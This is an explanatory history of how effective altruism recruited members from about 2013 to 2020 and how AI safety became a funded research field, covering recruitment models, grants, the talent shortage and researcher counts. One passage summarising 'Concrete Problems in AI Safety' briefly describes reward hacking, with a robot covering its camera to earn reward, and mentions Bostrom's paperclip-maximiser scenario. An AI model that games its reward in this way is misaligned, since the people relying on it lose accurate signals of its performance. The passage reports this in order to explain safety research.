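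His conclusions differed by cause. Global poverty charities already had well-tested programmes, and a shortage of direct work was not holding back the movement's growth. He therefore thought most people could do more for poverty, at the margin, by recruiting than by adding to that work. This applied to donors too, because he counted earning to give as direct work. But he did not want anyone to abandon the poverty work, which attracted supporters and taught the movement how to help.

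Efforts to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, had produced much less visible progress. Sceptics could reasonably ask what anyone could do. Cotton-Barratt argued that in such a field, direct work that demonstrates a credible way to help may be the best recruiting tool. He would even choose a project that made the field credible over one that achieved more in the short term.

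He also tried to estimate the dollar value of a recruit. He assumed that EA had 3,000 people who each did $5,000 worth of direct work a year, and that it was gaining ten people a day. His guesses at its eventual output averaged about $10 billion a year. One more person would bring that future forward by a tenth of a day, which he cut to a fortieth of a day because joining takes many steps. That made a recruit worth $700,000, which he lowered to $300,000 after further discounts. He valued a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion at $150,000. He said these numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", but that he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

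In a foreword added in November 2017, he stood by the paper's points but said he would now write it differently. He had used poverty as the main example because it seemed standard for his readers, and he had since become more confident that it was not the most important idea to promote. He had also not accounted for how hard it is to coordinate a large group. Doubling a movement's size might add much less than double its value, and people differ greatly in what they can contribute. For some problems, the ideal community might contain most of the people best placed to help and few others. An EA Forum topic page on growth also warns that a rapid influx of people with particular interests could slowly shift the whole movement towards those interests.

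### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and simplifies Cotton-Barratt's treatment of inclination to the share of informed people who join. Suppose that 1% of a population of 1,000,000 know about a movement and 5% of those join, giving it 500 members. A publicity campaign then doubles awareness to 2% but annoys people, so that only 3% of those who know about the movement now join. Membership rises to 600, so the campaign looks like a success. But if everyone eventually hears of the movement, it will have 30,000 members, when it could have had 50,000.

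How soon this matters depends on how quickly awareness spreads. Suppose it doubles every two years, with or without the campaign, until everyone knows. The publicised movement stays 20% larger for just over eleven years, then runs out of people to inform. The other movement overtakes it about six months later. Just over thirteen years from the start, the publicised movement has also lost its lead in member-years, the total years its members have served, and it falls another 20,000 behind each year after that.

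So publicity is better for a campaign that has to win within ten years. It is also better if the annoyance wears off quickly, because the movement then keeps the extra awareness and loses little.

### How well the model holds up

Cotton-Barratt's case for advocacy depends heavily on reputations lasting. In his example of the controversial campaign, the 300 recruits bring forward about 81,000 person-years of work, but the campaign's damage reduces the work done by 10,000 person-years a year once growth stops. The campaign is therefore worth running if people forget the controversy within about eight years of that point. When Cotton-Barratt allowed for opinions fading in a rough spreadsheet, the value of changing an opinion fell by a factor of four.

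Commenters on the Cotton-Barratt thread questioned other assumptions. One thought it plausible that the movement had a natural maximum size and that people's inclination towards it was very hard to change, two of the conditions that favour publicity. They also thought Cotton-Barratt had ruled out saturation too quickly, because the movement could run out of reachable people who would ever want to join, even though there might be endless good to do.

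*Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?* later developed a similar idea. Its author had never converted anybody, even friends who accepted every step of the argument, and suspected that some people are already effective altruists by temperament before they find the community. That would explain why growth levelled off, if the campaigns of 2013–2015 had already reached most of those people. A simpler explanation also fits the slowdown. A commenter recalled that the organisations had sought mass media coverage around 2015 and then deliberately stopped, to make better use of the people and money they already had.

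The model also assumes that growth comes mainly from existing members. Growth was level before 2013 and came in bursts during pledge drives, which fits that assumption badly. If new members come mostly from promotion, a recruit contributes their own work but doesn't bring all of the movement's later growth forward, and the 25-year valuation is far too high.

The movement's final size affects the estimate even more. The calculation that gave $700,000 per recruit gives only about $2,400 if EA reaches the 10,000 highly engaged members Todd later expected and each contributes $5,000 of work a year. That is about half of what one member contributes in a year. Todd counted only the most committed people, and slower growth would raise the figure because each recruit would put the movement further ahead of schedule. Even so, the original estimate depends mostly on the chance that EA becomes enormous.

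Better data could settle some of this. Cotton-Barratt listed five things to find out: how large the movement is likely to become, how many people know about it, how fast it is growing, how quickly changes in attitude fade, and how far they spread between people. Membership counts and web traffic help estimate only the growth rate. The EA Survey covers only people who have already joined, so it can't show how many others heard about EA and disliked it. A better test would survey the same members of the general public repeatedly over several years, asking whether they have heard of EA and what they think of it. Cotton-Barratt also suggested market research into how different descriptions affect people's willingness to take part. He had looked for answers in academic work on social movements, but found that it dealt mostly with short-term effects.

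The opposing argument is that a small movement loses more by waiting than it gains by protecting its reputation. Cotton-Barratt's formula can also support this view. If a movement of 10,000 people is heading for 100,000, a year's delay loses 90,000 person-years of work. The same delay at 80,000 members loses only 20,000. Suppose the small movement holds back for a year to avoid permanently losing 1% of its eventual members. It keeps 1,000 more people, but needs ninety years at full size to make up for the delay. If holding back saves 20%, it needs four and a half years. Caution is therefore very useful for preventing a serious and lasting scandal, but of little use for avoiding minor annoyance among a few newspaper readers.

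Delay can also leave a movement short of recruits later. Rethink Priorities' *Is EA growing?* found that by 2018 fewer people were discovering EA, while donations and career changes remained near their highest levels. It attributed this largely to a deliberate shift towards passing the ideas on accurately, known as fidelity, and warned that a shortage of newcomers could reduce the movement's impact a few years later.

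## Slower growth and a preference for committed recruits, 2017–2019

By 2017, some of the people who had publicised effective altruism were unhappy with the impression they had given the public. Outsiders often thought EA meant earning as much as possible and donating to GiveWell's recommended charities. CEA, which had once made press coverage a priority, now put its effort into conferences, local groups and help for people already involved. 80,000 Hours told readers that the movement needed skilled staff more than donations.

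### The fidelity model

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) gave CEA's reasons for turning away from the mass media. Vaughan used four criteria to judge how accurately a method of outreach passes on an idea. Breadth is how many ideas the method can cover, and depth is how much nuance it can add. Environment is whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. Feedback is whether the speaker can find out what people have misunderstood and adjust the message. A long private conversation does well on these criteria, while a heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four.

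Vaughan's main example was earning to give. MacAskill had written a 15-page philosophy paper about it, covering questions such as who would otherwise take the well-paid job. Newspapers turned this into headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." In Cotton-Barratt's model, such articles make people more aware of EA without making them like it more. Vaughan also mentioned the risk of dilution, in which a "high-impact cause" comes to mean any cause with some evidence behind it, though he was unsure how serious this was.

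The fidelity model has no measurements behind it, and it doesn't by itself show that conferences are better than newspapers. Suppose 100,000 people read an article and 1% understand it, while 500 people attend a conference and 80% understand it. The article has informed 1,000 people and the conference 400. To prefer the conference, you have to believe that the 99,000 confused readers do some harm, or that people who learn about EA from an article rarely act on it. Vaughan later acknowledged that some misunderstandings do less harm than others, and that effective giving seemed a fairly safe idea to spread.

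Sotala (2017), in *An argument for broad and inclusive "mindset-focused EA"*, favoured reaching many more people by teaching EA concepts to those already committed to other causes, even causes that most effective altruists thought ineffective. The concepts would help them do better within those causes. He expected this to improve the wider culture in the long run, but CEA took the opposite approach.

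### Whether to translate

After a year of research on how EA might develop in China, Todd (2018) argued in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* that most translation should wait. He thought it should wait longest for languages such as Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic, whose speakers' cultures differed most from the one where EA began.

His main worry was what he called "lock in". Articles and websites stay around for years, and first impressions are hard to change. 80,000 Hours had repeatedly said that earning to give was not usually the best option, but many people still thought it was the organisation's main advice. The movement could still avoid such misconceptions in a country that had not yet heard of EA.

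Good translation was also difficult. The first Chinese name for effective altruism implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One possible term for existential risk was very close to the name of a computer game. Todd suggested that a Chinese introduction might quote Mozi, who wrote about universal concern for others around 400 BC, instead of Peter Singer. He now thought *Doing Good Better*, the obvious book to translate, focused too much on charity and global health.

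Todd proposed starting with friends, bilingual members and their contacts. Once a community had about 100 people, it could write its own material and test it on them, and only later publish it. He thought a few committed people were worth more than hundreds with a passing interest. Someone who puts in ten times the effort, for instance by giving 20% of their income when others give 2%, and is ten times as effective does 100 times as much good.

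David Moss, a researcher who worked on the EA Survey, replied that most of these were arguments against mass publicity. Leaders of small groups had told him they wanted texts in their own language to share with a few members, who otherwise had to struggle through English. He also doubted that waiting would produce a final version worth translating, since EA's ideas would probably keep changing. In his view, waiting would improve the message somewhat but would mean several years of delay.

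Organisers in Europe had tried both approaches to some extent. A member of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked in Germany and Switzerland, strongly agreed with Todd. Singer's and MacAskill's books had appeared in German, but much of the more advanced material had not. Journalists kept asking about donations, and many of their articles quoted Singer's views on infanticide. A Czech organiser reported better results from conferences, a few translated articles and short messages in the media. Todd pointed out that the Czech group had begun with people who already knew the English-language material, and asked how well its newcomers understood EA.

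The German experience is evidence that early impressions last, but it also supports Moss, because the trouble came partly from translating the early books but not later material. Neither case shows what would have happened with a slower start. The Czech organiser thought a longer wait might have ended his group, because its core members had attractive alternatives, such as machine learning research or founding a company. Building connections abroad first was also expensive, since attending a conference in Oxford would have cost him more than a month's disposable income on his academic salary alone.

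Personal contact is not always safer either. A Chinese commenter recalled missionary friends saying, about ten years earlier, that police closely monitored and sometimes harassed them. Others suggested starting outreach in smaller places, where mistakes would do less damage, for example in Taiwan before mainland China.

Todd later said he might have been too negative about small countries with similar cultures, and that he wished he had stressed how important expansion was. He still wanted to build a capable team of native speakers first, then invest heavily in it.

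### The funnel and the value of a recruit

In spring 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published several simple models of how its community worked (*CEA update, May 2018*, 2018). One borrowed the idea of a sales funnel, in which many people hear of a product, fewer look into it and fewer still buy it. CEA matched its projects to the steps by which people became more involved.

| Step | CEA's main projects for it |
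|---|---|
| Audience to followers | Newsletter, local groups |
| Followers to participants | Local groups, Giving What We Can, locally organised EAGx conferences, online content |
| Participants to contributors | EA Global, internships |
| Contributors to core | Grants, coaching and events for selected individuals |
| Core to leadership | Some events for leaders, but no direct attempt to change their number |

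*The Concentric Circles model*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), defines these groups. The audience has not engaged with EA but might like it. Followers have spent a couple of hours on it and find its ideas plausible, but don't act on them. Participants understand the ideas well and want to act. CEA was concentrating on moving contributors into the core, because it thought many of them were willing and able to work full-time on the most pressing problems.

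It explained this choice with a formula, in Centre for Effective Altruism's *A three-factor model of community building*:

*good done = resources × dedication × realization*

Resources are the money, skills and influence a person has. Dedication is the share of them the person devotes to helping others, and realization is how efficiently they use that share. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives 10% to a charity that can provide a year of healthy life for $1,000 pays for five such years annually.

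CEA believed that each factor varied more than tenfold within the community, so some people could be expected to do at least 1,000 times as much good as others. Because the factors multiply, improving one does more good in a person who already has a lot of the others. Persuading the $50,000 earner to give 20% adds five years of healthy life a year, while persuading someone who earns $500,000 to make the same change adds 50.

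But that comparison leaves out how hard each person is to persuade. If the richer donor takes ten times as much work, persuading either one is an equally good use of a recruiter's time. CEA allowed for this, and expected it to be harder to improve people who already scored highly. The factor of 1,000 is also only useful if recruiters can tell in advance who will do the most good. CEA argued that they could, imperfectly, but its evidence was mostly indirect, such as differences in salaries and in academic citations. For example, EA organisations said they would pay two to seven times more for senior hires than for junior ones.

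CEA worried that judging people in this way could give members a justification for excluding others, and that it could encourage groupthink if CEA rated people by how much they agreed with its view that the long-term future matters most. It still concluded that it should focus less on the number of members and more on helping existing members do more, and it set up a team to work with selected individuals.

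Agarwalla and Khandelwal criticised the funnel for treating involvement as a single path towards the centre, when many people take other routes. They also called it "inward-facing" because it tracks how people move into the movement, not what they do outside it. A civil servant who learns something from EA, uses it at work and never attends another event counts as a loss in the funnel, however much good they do. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* treats engagement as only roughly related to impact, but local organisers could easily take engagement as the goal.

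### Paying people to run local groups

Volunteers had run most local groups. In February 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000 to their organisers, mainly so that promising groups could have paid staff (*Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants*, 2018). The standard grant for a full-time organiser was $35,000 for a year's living costs and $10,000 for the group's expenses.

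CEA had rejected similar plans before, because the best organisers could usually do something else valuable with their time, and because people rarely start a better group in a city that already has a stable one. By 2018 it thought the case had improved, because more people were hearing of EA and needed somewhere to go, some groups had impressed it, and the movement had money but lacked people with certain skills. It chose groups for the commitment and understanding of their core members, and put little weight on attendance. When judging organisers, it asked whether it would be excited to have ten or a hundred more people like them in the community.

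By October, CEA (2018) had made 22 offers worth $623,000, more than it had planned, because the applicants were better than expected. It judged the grants mainly by group members' careers. In the first year it counted how many members reached at least the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas, and after that how many went on to work in those areas. CEA knew this could lead organisers to push members towards unsuitable jobs, and said it would also credit other results.

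CEA hoped that within a few years groups might have the equivalent of 50 full-time organisers and more than 100 members entering high-priority positions each year. At $45,000 each, the organisers would cost $2.25 million a year, or $22,500 for each of 100 positions. If only one in ten of those members owed their career to the group, each extra career would cost $225,000. That could still be worthwhile, depending on the job, but the programme's measure included all ten members, whether or not they owed their careers to the group.

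CEA made 30 grants totalling $874,962 in 2019. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Update on CEA’s group support and EA Community Building Grants* (2019) notes that two other organisations stopped supporting group organisers directly that year, which left groups more dependent on CEA. A committee that distributed donations for movement building wrote in EA Funds' *July 2019* (2019) that the grant programme's initial results seemed positive. CEA had planned a fuller evaluation for that summer, but put other work first and later said it would not publish one before the end of 2020.

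School outreach suited the new emphasis on committed recruits less well, because school classes aren't selected for commitment. Students for High-Impact Charity ran workshops for secondary school students in 2018, then suspended its outreach in 2019. Its organisers had struggled to keep students involved after the workshops ended.

### A shortage of staff and a shortage of jobs

The careers advice had started to change earlier, as large donors committed more money. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) urged people to think less about donating and more about doing the work themselves. In AI safety, for example, donors were ready to give more but could not find enough people to fund. Annual surveys of EA organisations from 2017 to 2019 supported the new advice. In 2019, the organisations rated their shortage of talent at 3 out of 5 on average, and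 their shortage of money at 1.

Many readers took this to mean that EA organisations would be eager to hire them. In 2019, a pseudonymous job-seeker reported in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* that they had applied for 20 positions in 12 months, mostly in movement building, grantmaking and work on the long-term future, and received no offers. The job-seeker bitterly imagined the movement explaining that when it said it needed people, it "meant capable people". If they had known how competitive these jobs were, they would have chosen applications more carefully and probably started looking at other useful careers sooner.

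One person's applications can't show how hard the jobs were to get in general, though other people reported similar experiences, including one who had applied for about 30 roles in 2019. But an organisation can be very short of staff and still reject nearly everybody. Suppose it needs someone to lead a research team, and 200 people apply, none of whom has led one. The vacancy stays open, and the applicants conclude that there was no shortage. Hiring all of them would not help much, because somebody would have to train and manage them. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference guide, also cites Vipul Naik's suggestion that organisations may be short of talent because they pay too little.

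80,000 Hours had tried to correct the message in November 2018, before the job-seeker's post, and admitted that the confusion was "partly our fault". It now said that problem areas lack particular skills but are rarely short of talent in general. In April 2019 it added a warning to the original article. The need for talent also depends on the cause. Someone who thinks global poverty is the most pressing problem may still do best by earning to give, because charities that distribute malaria nets can use much more money. The original message had also led people to focus on organisations that called themselves EA, which employ only a few of the people doing useful work.

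### Had effective altruism stopped growing?

Rethink Priorities found that fewer people were discovering EA by 2018, based partly on declines in Google searches and Wikipedia views. Readers of its report also worked out from archived pages and the group's own records that the EA Facebook group had gained roughly 4,100 members in 2015, 3,400 in 2016, 2,400 in 2017 and 900 in 2018. More people than ever took the EA Survey in 2018, but mainly because the EA newsletter had promoted it in a separate email. Donations and career changes remained high, but they too were rising more slowly.

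In 2021, *Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?* turned these worries into a much-discussed claim. Its author, who blogged as Applied Divinity Studies, wanted to know why growth had stalled while funders were spending more to promote it. In a follow-up the blogger set out the main series:

- Google searches for "effective altruism" rose quickly from 2013, peaked in 2017 and fell back to about their 2015 level.
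- The money GiveWell directed to charities jumped between 2014 and 2015, then levelled off.
- Open Philanthropy's grants peaked in 2017.
- Giving What We Can kept gaining members, but its annual growth rate peaked in 2015.

The Open Philanthropy and Giving What We Can figures are weaker evidence than they look. Open Philanthropy told the blogger that its database recorded grants when it paid them. It had paid some of its largest 2016 grants in January 2017 and many of its 2017 grants that December, so the 2017 total included grants from both years. Giving What We Can's growth rate would fall even if the same number of people joined each year. A society of 1,000 people that gains 500 a year grows by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third.

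Todd agreed that the number of people EA reached each year was probably not growing. He thought the money committed to EA and the number of people willing to change careers were still growing by perhaps 20% a year, though he had no good source for that figure. Another commenter listed things that had grown since 2015, including the number of local groups. Moss objected that much of this growth could result from earlier recruitment. People often started groups only after a few years in the movement, so the number of groups could keep rising for some time after the yearly number of newcomers stopped growing. He still thought EA had grown, because more than 60% of respondents to the 2019 survey had joined since 2015, though that figure excludes earlier members who had since left.

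One commenter also offered a more optimistic explanation for flat interest, comparing EA to the entrance hall at a house party. The number of people in the hall can stay the same while more and more pass through to other rooms, such as AI safety or animal advocacy. This may well explain some of the flat measures of activity in EA itself, but not why fewer people were looking it up for the first time.

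Todd attributed the slowdown to leaders deliberately holding back after the publicity of 2015. 80,000 Hours moved towards in-depth articles and a podcast, MacAskill concentrated on research, and CEA scaled down Giving What We Can. The newsletter's Facebook advertising also stopped in 2017. This explanation fits the decline after 2017 well, but it is less convincing for anything that levelled off in 2015, since the fidelity model appeared two years later and CEA was still running a large pledge drive in the winter of 2016–17. Even where leaders did hold back, more promotion might not have worked.

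Giving What We Can's growth is the closest thing to a test of the blogger's theory that EA had already reached most of the people who would ever like it. The organisation had gone years without a full-time leader when Luke Freeman took over in 2020, and within a few months it was gaining members faster than ever in absolute terms. If nearly everyone who might pledge had already heard of it, one person's work should not have made so much difference. Todd had a similar worry, that a movement that keeps turning interested people into committed ones without finding new people to interest will eventually run out of people to recruit.

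## How AI safety became a paid research field, 2014–2020

By 2013 MIRI had plenty of readers but few people who could do its research. Over the next few years, people worried about AI tried a second strategy, which was to win over scientists who already worked on AI and to pay universities and other institutions to take up the problem. An interested professor doesn't have to join a community or sign a pledge. Professors already have students and a reputation, and can help make a subject respectable for others to work on.

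*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives two more reasons why such people were worth persuading. Politicians and company directors listen to them, and they can put pressure on their employers because companies compete for a small number of specialists. In April 2018, for example, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military contract, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract.

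### A book and a closed meeting

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended, and that people might be unable to stop it. Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments online for years, but a scientist or investor could cite a book by an Oxford academic without defending a group blog.

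*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) dates the field's rapid growth from the book, and suggests that the book was arguably a piece of outreach. The timing alone is weak evidence that the book caused the growth. The best evidence of its influence may be that Elon Musk publicly recommended it in August 2014 and gave $10 million the following January for research on keeping AI beneficial, though he may already have been worried about AI.

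The money went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit. FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced the gift and reported on the institute's first conference, held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January. FLI and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for the event, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

The Puerto Rico conference was very different from the Singularity Summit, which had put well-known speakers in front of a large audience but won few of them over. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers brought leading AI researchers together with experts in economics, law and ethics. They kept journalists out, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. Researchers could therefore admit to being worried, or call the worry silly, without being quoted in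 the press.

Afterwards the organisers published a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI. More than 8,000 people had signed the letter by 2020. Hardly anyone wants AI to be unsafe or harmful, so the count is weak evidence of how many signatories feared a catastrophe. But a cautious researcher could now raise the subject and point to eminent colleagues who had signed.

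With Musk's gift, FLI could also pay people to work on the priorities. It awarded grants in 2015, but university bureaucracies take months to pass money on, so *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumes that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The grants supported many small projects, which was a quick way to interest researchers at different universities. Because the grants were temporary, the analysis warned that funding could fall sharply in 2018, though it expressed hope that larger centres would hire the people trained on the early projects.

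### Stating the worry in machine-learning terms

Bostrom's book gave a machine-learning researcher little to test, because no superintelligent machine existed. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. It named five problems, which are easy to picture with a cleaning robot:

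- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases.
- **Reward hacking:** it gets a reward when it sees no dirt, so it covers its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner can't inspect every room, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try new ways of cleaning, but not push a wet mop into a socket.
- **Robustness to distributional shift:** it learned to clean offices and now has to work safely in a factory.

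Each problem has a more alarming version. An extreme case of side effects, for example, is Bostrom's imagined machine that is told to make paperclips and destroys everything else in the process. But a doctoral student could study reward hacking in a computer game and publish the results at an ordinary conference, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

It is less clear how much such work helps with the danger that Bostrom described. Companies have reason to work on robustness anyway, because it makes their products better. *Concrete Problems* gained the field many useful researchers if methods developed on today's systems carry over to much more capable ones, but mainly papers if they don't. MIRI hedged by devoting about half its research to a machine-learning agenda from 2016, although its original agenda had little to do with deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress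 in AI.

The *Concrete Problems* agenda was also short of senior researchers to lead it. In early 2017, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* called for more of them, and still described MIRI's agenda as the largest coherent research project.

### Centres, grants and new recruits

Three new institutions opened within a year. OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley, followed in August 2016, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in Cambridge that October. A centre can employ people for years and train students, which a one-off project grant rarely allows.

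Open Philanthropy, which had added money to FLI's programme, became the field's main private funder. It gave CHAI about $5.6 million in 2016 and OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2018 it began funding doctoral students in machine learning through a fellowship. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

The OpenAI grant shows why grant totals are a poor measure of how much safety research was done. It was nearly three times what *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* projected the whole field would spend in 2017. But the grant was for OpenAI's general support, and OpenAI probably had no more than one or two full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016.

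The same analysis estimated what organisations actually spent on AI safety:

| Year | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

In 2014 FHI and MIRI accounted for almost all spending on AI safety. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. Spending was still tiny, and Bostrom said that year that a company designing publicity for a razor blade might have more resources than all of humanity was spending on AI safety.

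Some of the growth reflects higher salaries. The analysis assumed that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, roughly ten times the cost of a lightly funded researcher at a non-profit. If five people who cost $30,000 each moved to a company, estimated spending would rise by $1.35 million even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Several key people did move from MIRI and FHI to OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

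Those moves also show how much the new institutions relied on recruits from the older communities. MIRI kept holding research workshops and started a summer fellowship with CFAR in 2015. In 2018, volunteers ran the first AI Safety Camp, where newcomers worked on research questions in small teams. This kind of recruitment was a substantial part of the field's budget. CFAR alone spent $920,000 in 2015 and may have accounted for more than a tenth of AI safety spending in 2017.

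The communities mostly attracted people at the start of their careers. An 80,000 Hours discussion group on AI safety had about 400 members by 2020, nearly all of them junior. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an EA Forum post from July 2020, gave this as a reason to value universities, which have a much larger supply of senior people able to supervise. A commenter doubted that these academics would help much, saying that most of those who supervised safety research didn't have good ideas about the long-term problem.

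People interested in policy had fewer routes into the field. Budgets for AI strategy (research on how society should handle advanced AI) grew by only about 20% in 2016, while total spending doubled. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* suggested this was because nobody had worked out what training such people needed, and proposed a doctoral or master's programme.

### What earlier fields suggested

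Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether funders could create a field on purpose. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, chose case studies partly for their similarity to AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) covers bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others more quickly.

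Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. In bioethics, private foundations helped start the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did. He put the cost at $10–20 million over about a decade.

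He also thought those funders had been lucky. American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, so when courts and government commissions wanted advice, they turned to the bioethicists. In Europe, medical societies kept control of the subject and bioethicists had much less influence. Funding seems to achieve more when the established profession has neglected a question, as AI researchers had mostly neglected superintelligence by 2014.

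Law and economics, the use of economic analysis in legal scholarship, grew by training people who already had influence. Henry Manne, an American law professor, ran economics courses for law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one. The Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at elite law schools, which pressured rival schools to do the same. Other parts of the conservative legal movement did badly at first. A 1980 report recommended that donors stop relying on local businesses and compete for ideas at universities instead, and many changed their approach.

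Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, was a cautionary example. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that could build things atom by atom, was another. Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to keep them out. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser was unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have failed to grow simply because their central claims were doubtful.

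He was also cautious about copying neoliberalism, whose supporters spent decades developing their ideas in universities and think tanks. Neoliberal policies benefit large companies and wealthy people, who could pay to promote them. Few other movements have natural allies this rich. AI safety had some in the technology industry, but its demands could also cost AI companies money.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often field-building succeeds, because Muehlhauser needed fields with good written histories, and a field that collapsed after two workshops is unlikely to have one. His report also came too late to influence the first steps in AI safety. The organizers of the Puerto Rico conference had already avoided the mistakes of cryonics by inviting established scientists and keeping the press away, although AI safety, like cryonics, had relied on a popular book before it had much technical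 work.

### How many people worked on it

The usual estimate for 2017 is a few dozen AI safety researchers. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, cites Benjamin Todd's figure of about 30. The "few dozen" in 80,000 Hours' field-building guide also seems to come from Todd, so it isn't independent confirmation. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2017 that the number was below 100. The staff counts in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* make 30 plausible. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had very few. These add up to about a dozen, not counting anyone at a university.

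The counts for around 2020 vary much more because they cover different groups.

| Who was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People working full-time on technical AI safety | about 50 | Vox, cited by McAleese |
| People who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a research site, since late 2018 | 94, of whom 37 were full-time | *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* |
| Researchers in a review of work published in 2019 | about 110 | *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* |
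| Names in the AI Watch database | 778 | *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* |

The database includes people who were inactive or worked on other risks, so 778 is far too high. The forum count excludes researchers who never posted there. A reasonable estimate is about 50 full-time technical researchers, which would mean growth of roughly 19% a year from Todd's 30.

McAleese also estimated the numbers for earlier years by assuming that each organisation grew steadily from zero in its founding year to its size in 2022. He dated DeepMind to 2012 and put its researchers at 20 in 2022, which implies eight in 2016. The estimate made at the time was three or four, most of whom had just arrived.

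All these numbers leave out academics whose work might help without being labelled AI safety. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimated their share of academic AI research with a formula:

*relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)*

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the share of that capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share of AI research directly about short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that helps with long-term safety. If there are 90,000 academics, C is 90%, CS and S are both 5%, and SL is 10%, then the relevant share is 0.95%, or 855 people. The post assumed that their work was 80% less effective than dedicated research, which makes them equivalent to 171 dedicated researchers, more than three times the full-time field. If SL is 1%, they are equivalent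 to 17.

One commenter thought the discount should be much larger, because solving the problem probably requires people who are deliberately trying to solve it. Another said that nobody would say animal welfare gets enough attention just because universities employ many zoologists.

### Deliberate work or progress in AI

80,000 Hours believes that AI safety would have grown much less without deliberate field-building. Its main evidence is a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field. Over 60% of them named a particular field-building project as one of the most important influences on their career choice. But Coefficient Giving funds many such projects, and someone who found the field through one of them might have found it another way. Most people now in the field also joined after 2020, so the survey is weaker evidence about the earlier years.

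The spending record is more direct evidence for 2014–2016. Donors chose to fund MIRI's expansion, which accounted for much of the growth in 2015, and FLI's grants, which accounted for much of the new academic work in 2016. Growth in industry is harder to credit to these donors. DeepMind and OpenAI could hire safety researchers because investors and technology companies expected AI to become valuable, although some of the people hired came from MIRI and FHI.

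AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as biased algorithms, built their own groups in the same years, including a machine-learning workshop on fairness in 2014 and the AI Now Institute in 2017. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and most collaboration stayed within one field or the other. Concern about AI was clearly growing well beyond the people Bostrom had alarmed. Without him and the early donors, there would probably still have been plenty of research on making AI systems reliable and fair, but much less on the risk of losing control of them.

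Muehlhauser's account of neoliberalism suggests how deliberate work and outside events can combine. Neoliberals had spent decades preparing when the economic crises of the 1970s discredited the prevailing policies, so politicians had an alternative ready to use. AI safety grew fairly slowly until about 2020, then much faster as language models improved. People who joined then found research questions, a few university centres and some paid jobs already in place, but only a few dozen full-time researchers to teach them.

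## Campus groups, invited workshops and a surge of money, 2020–2022

CEA had been paying local organisers since 2018. Over the next few years, it and other funders came to think that the best place for organisers was a university, because students still have a career to choose. When CEA advertised for campus staff in 2021, it described university as the last time most people will seriously consider so many careers.

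### From the student fair to a job

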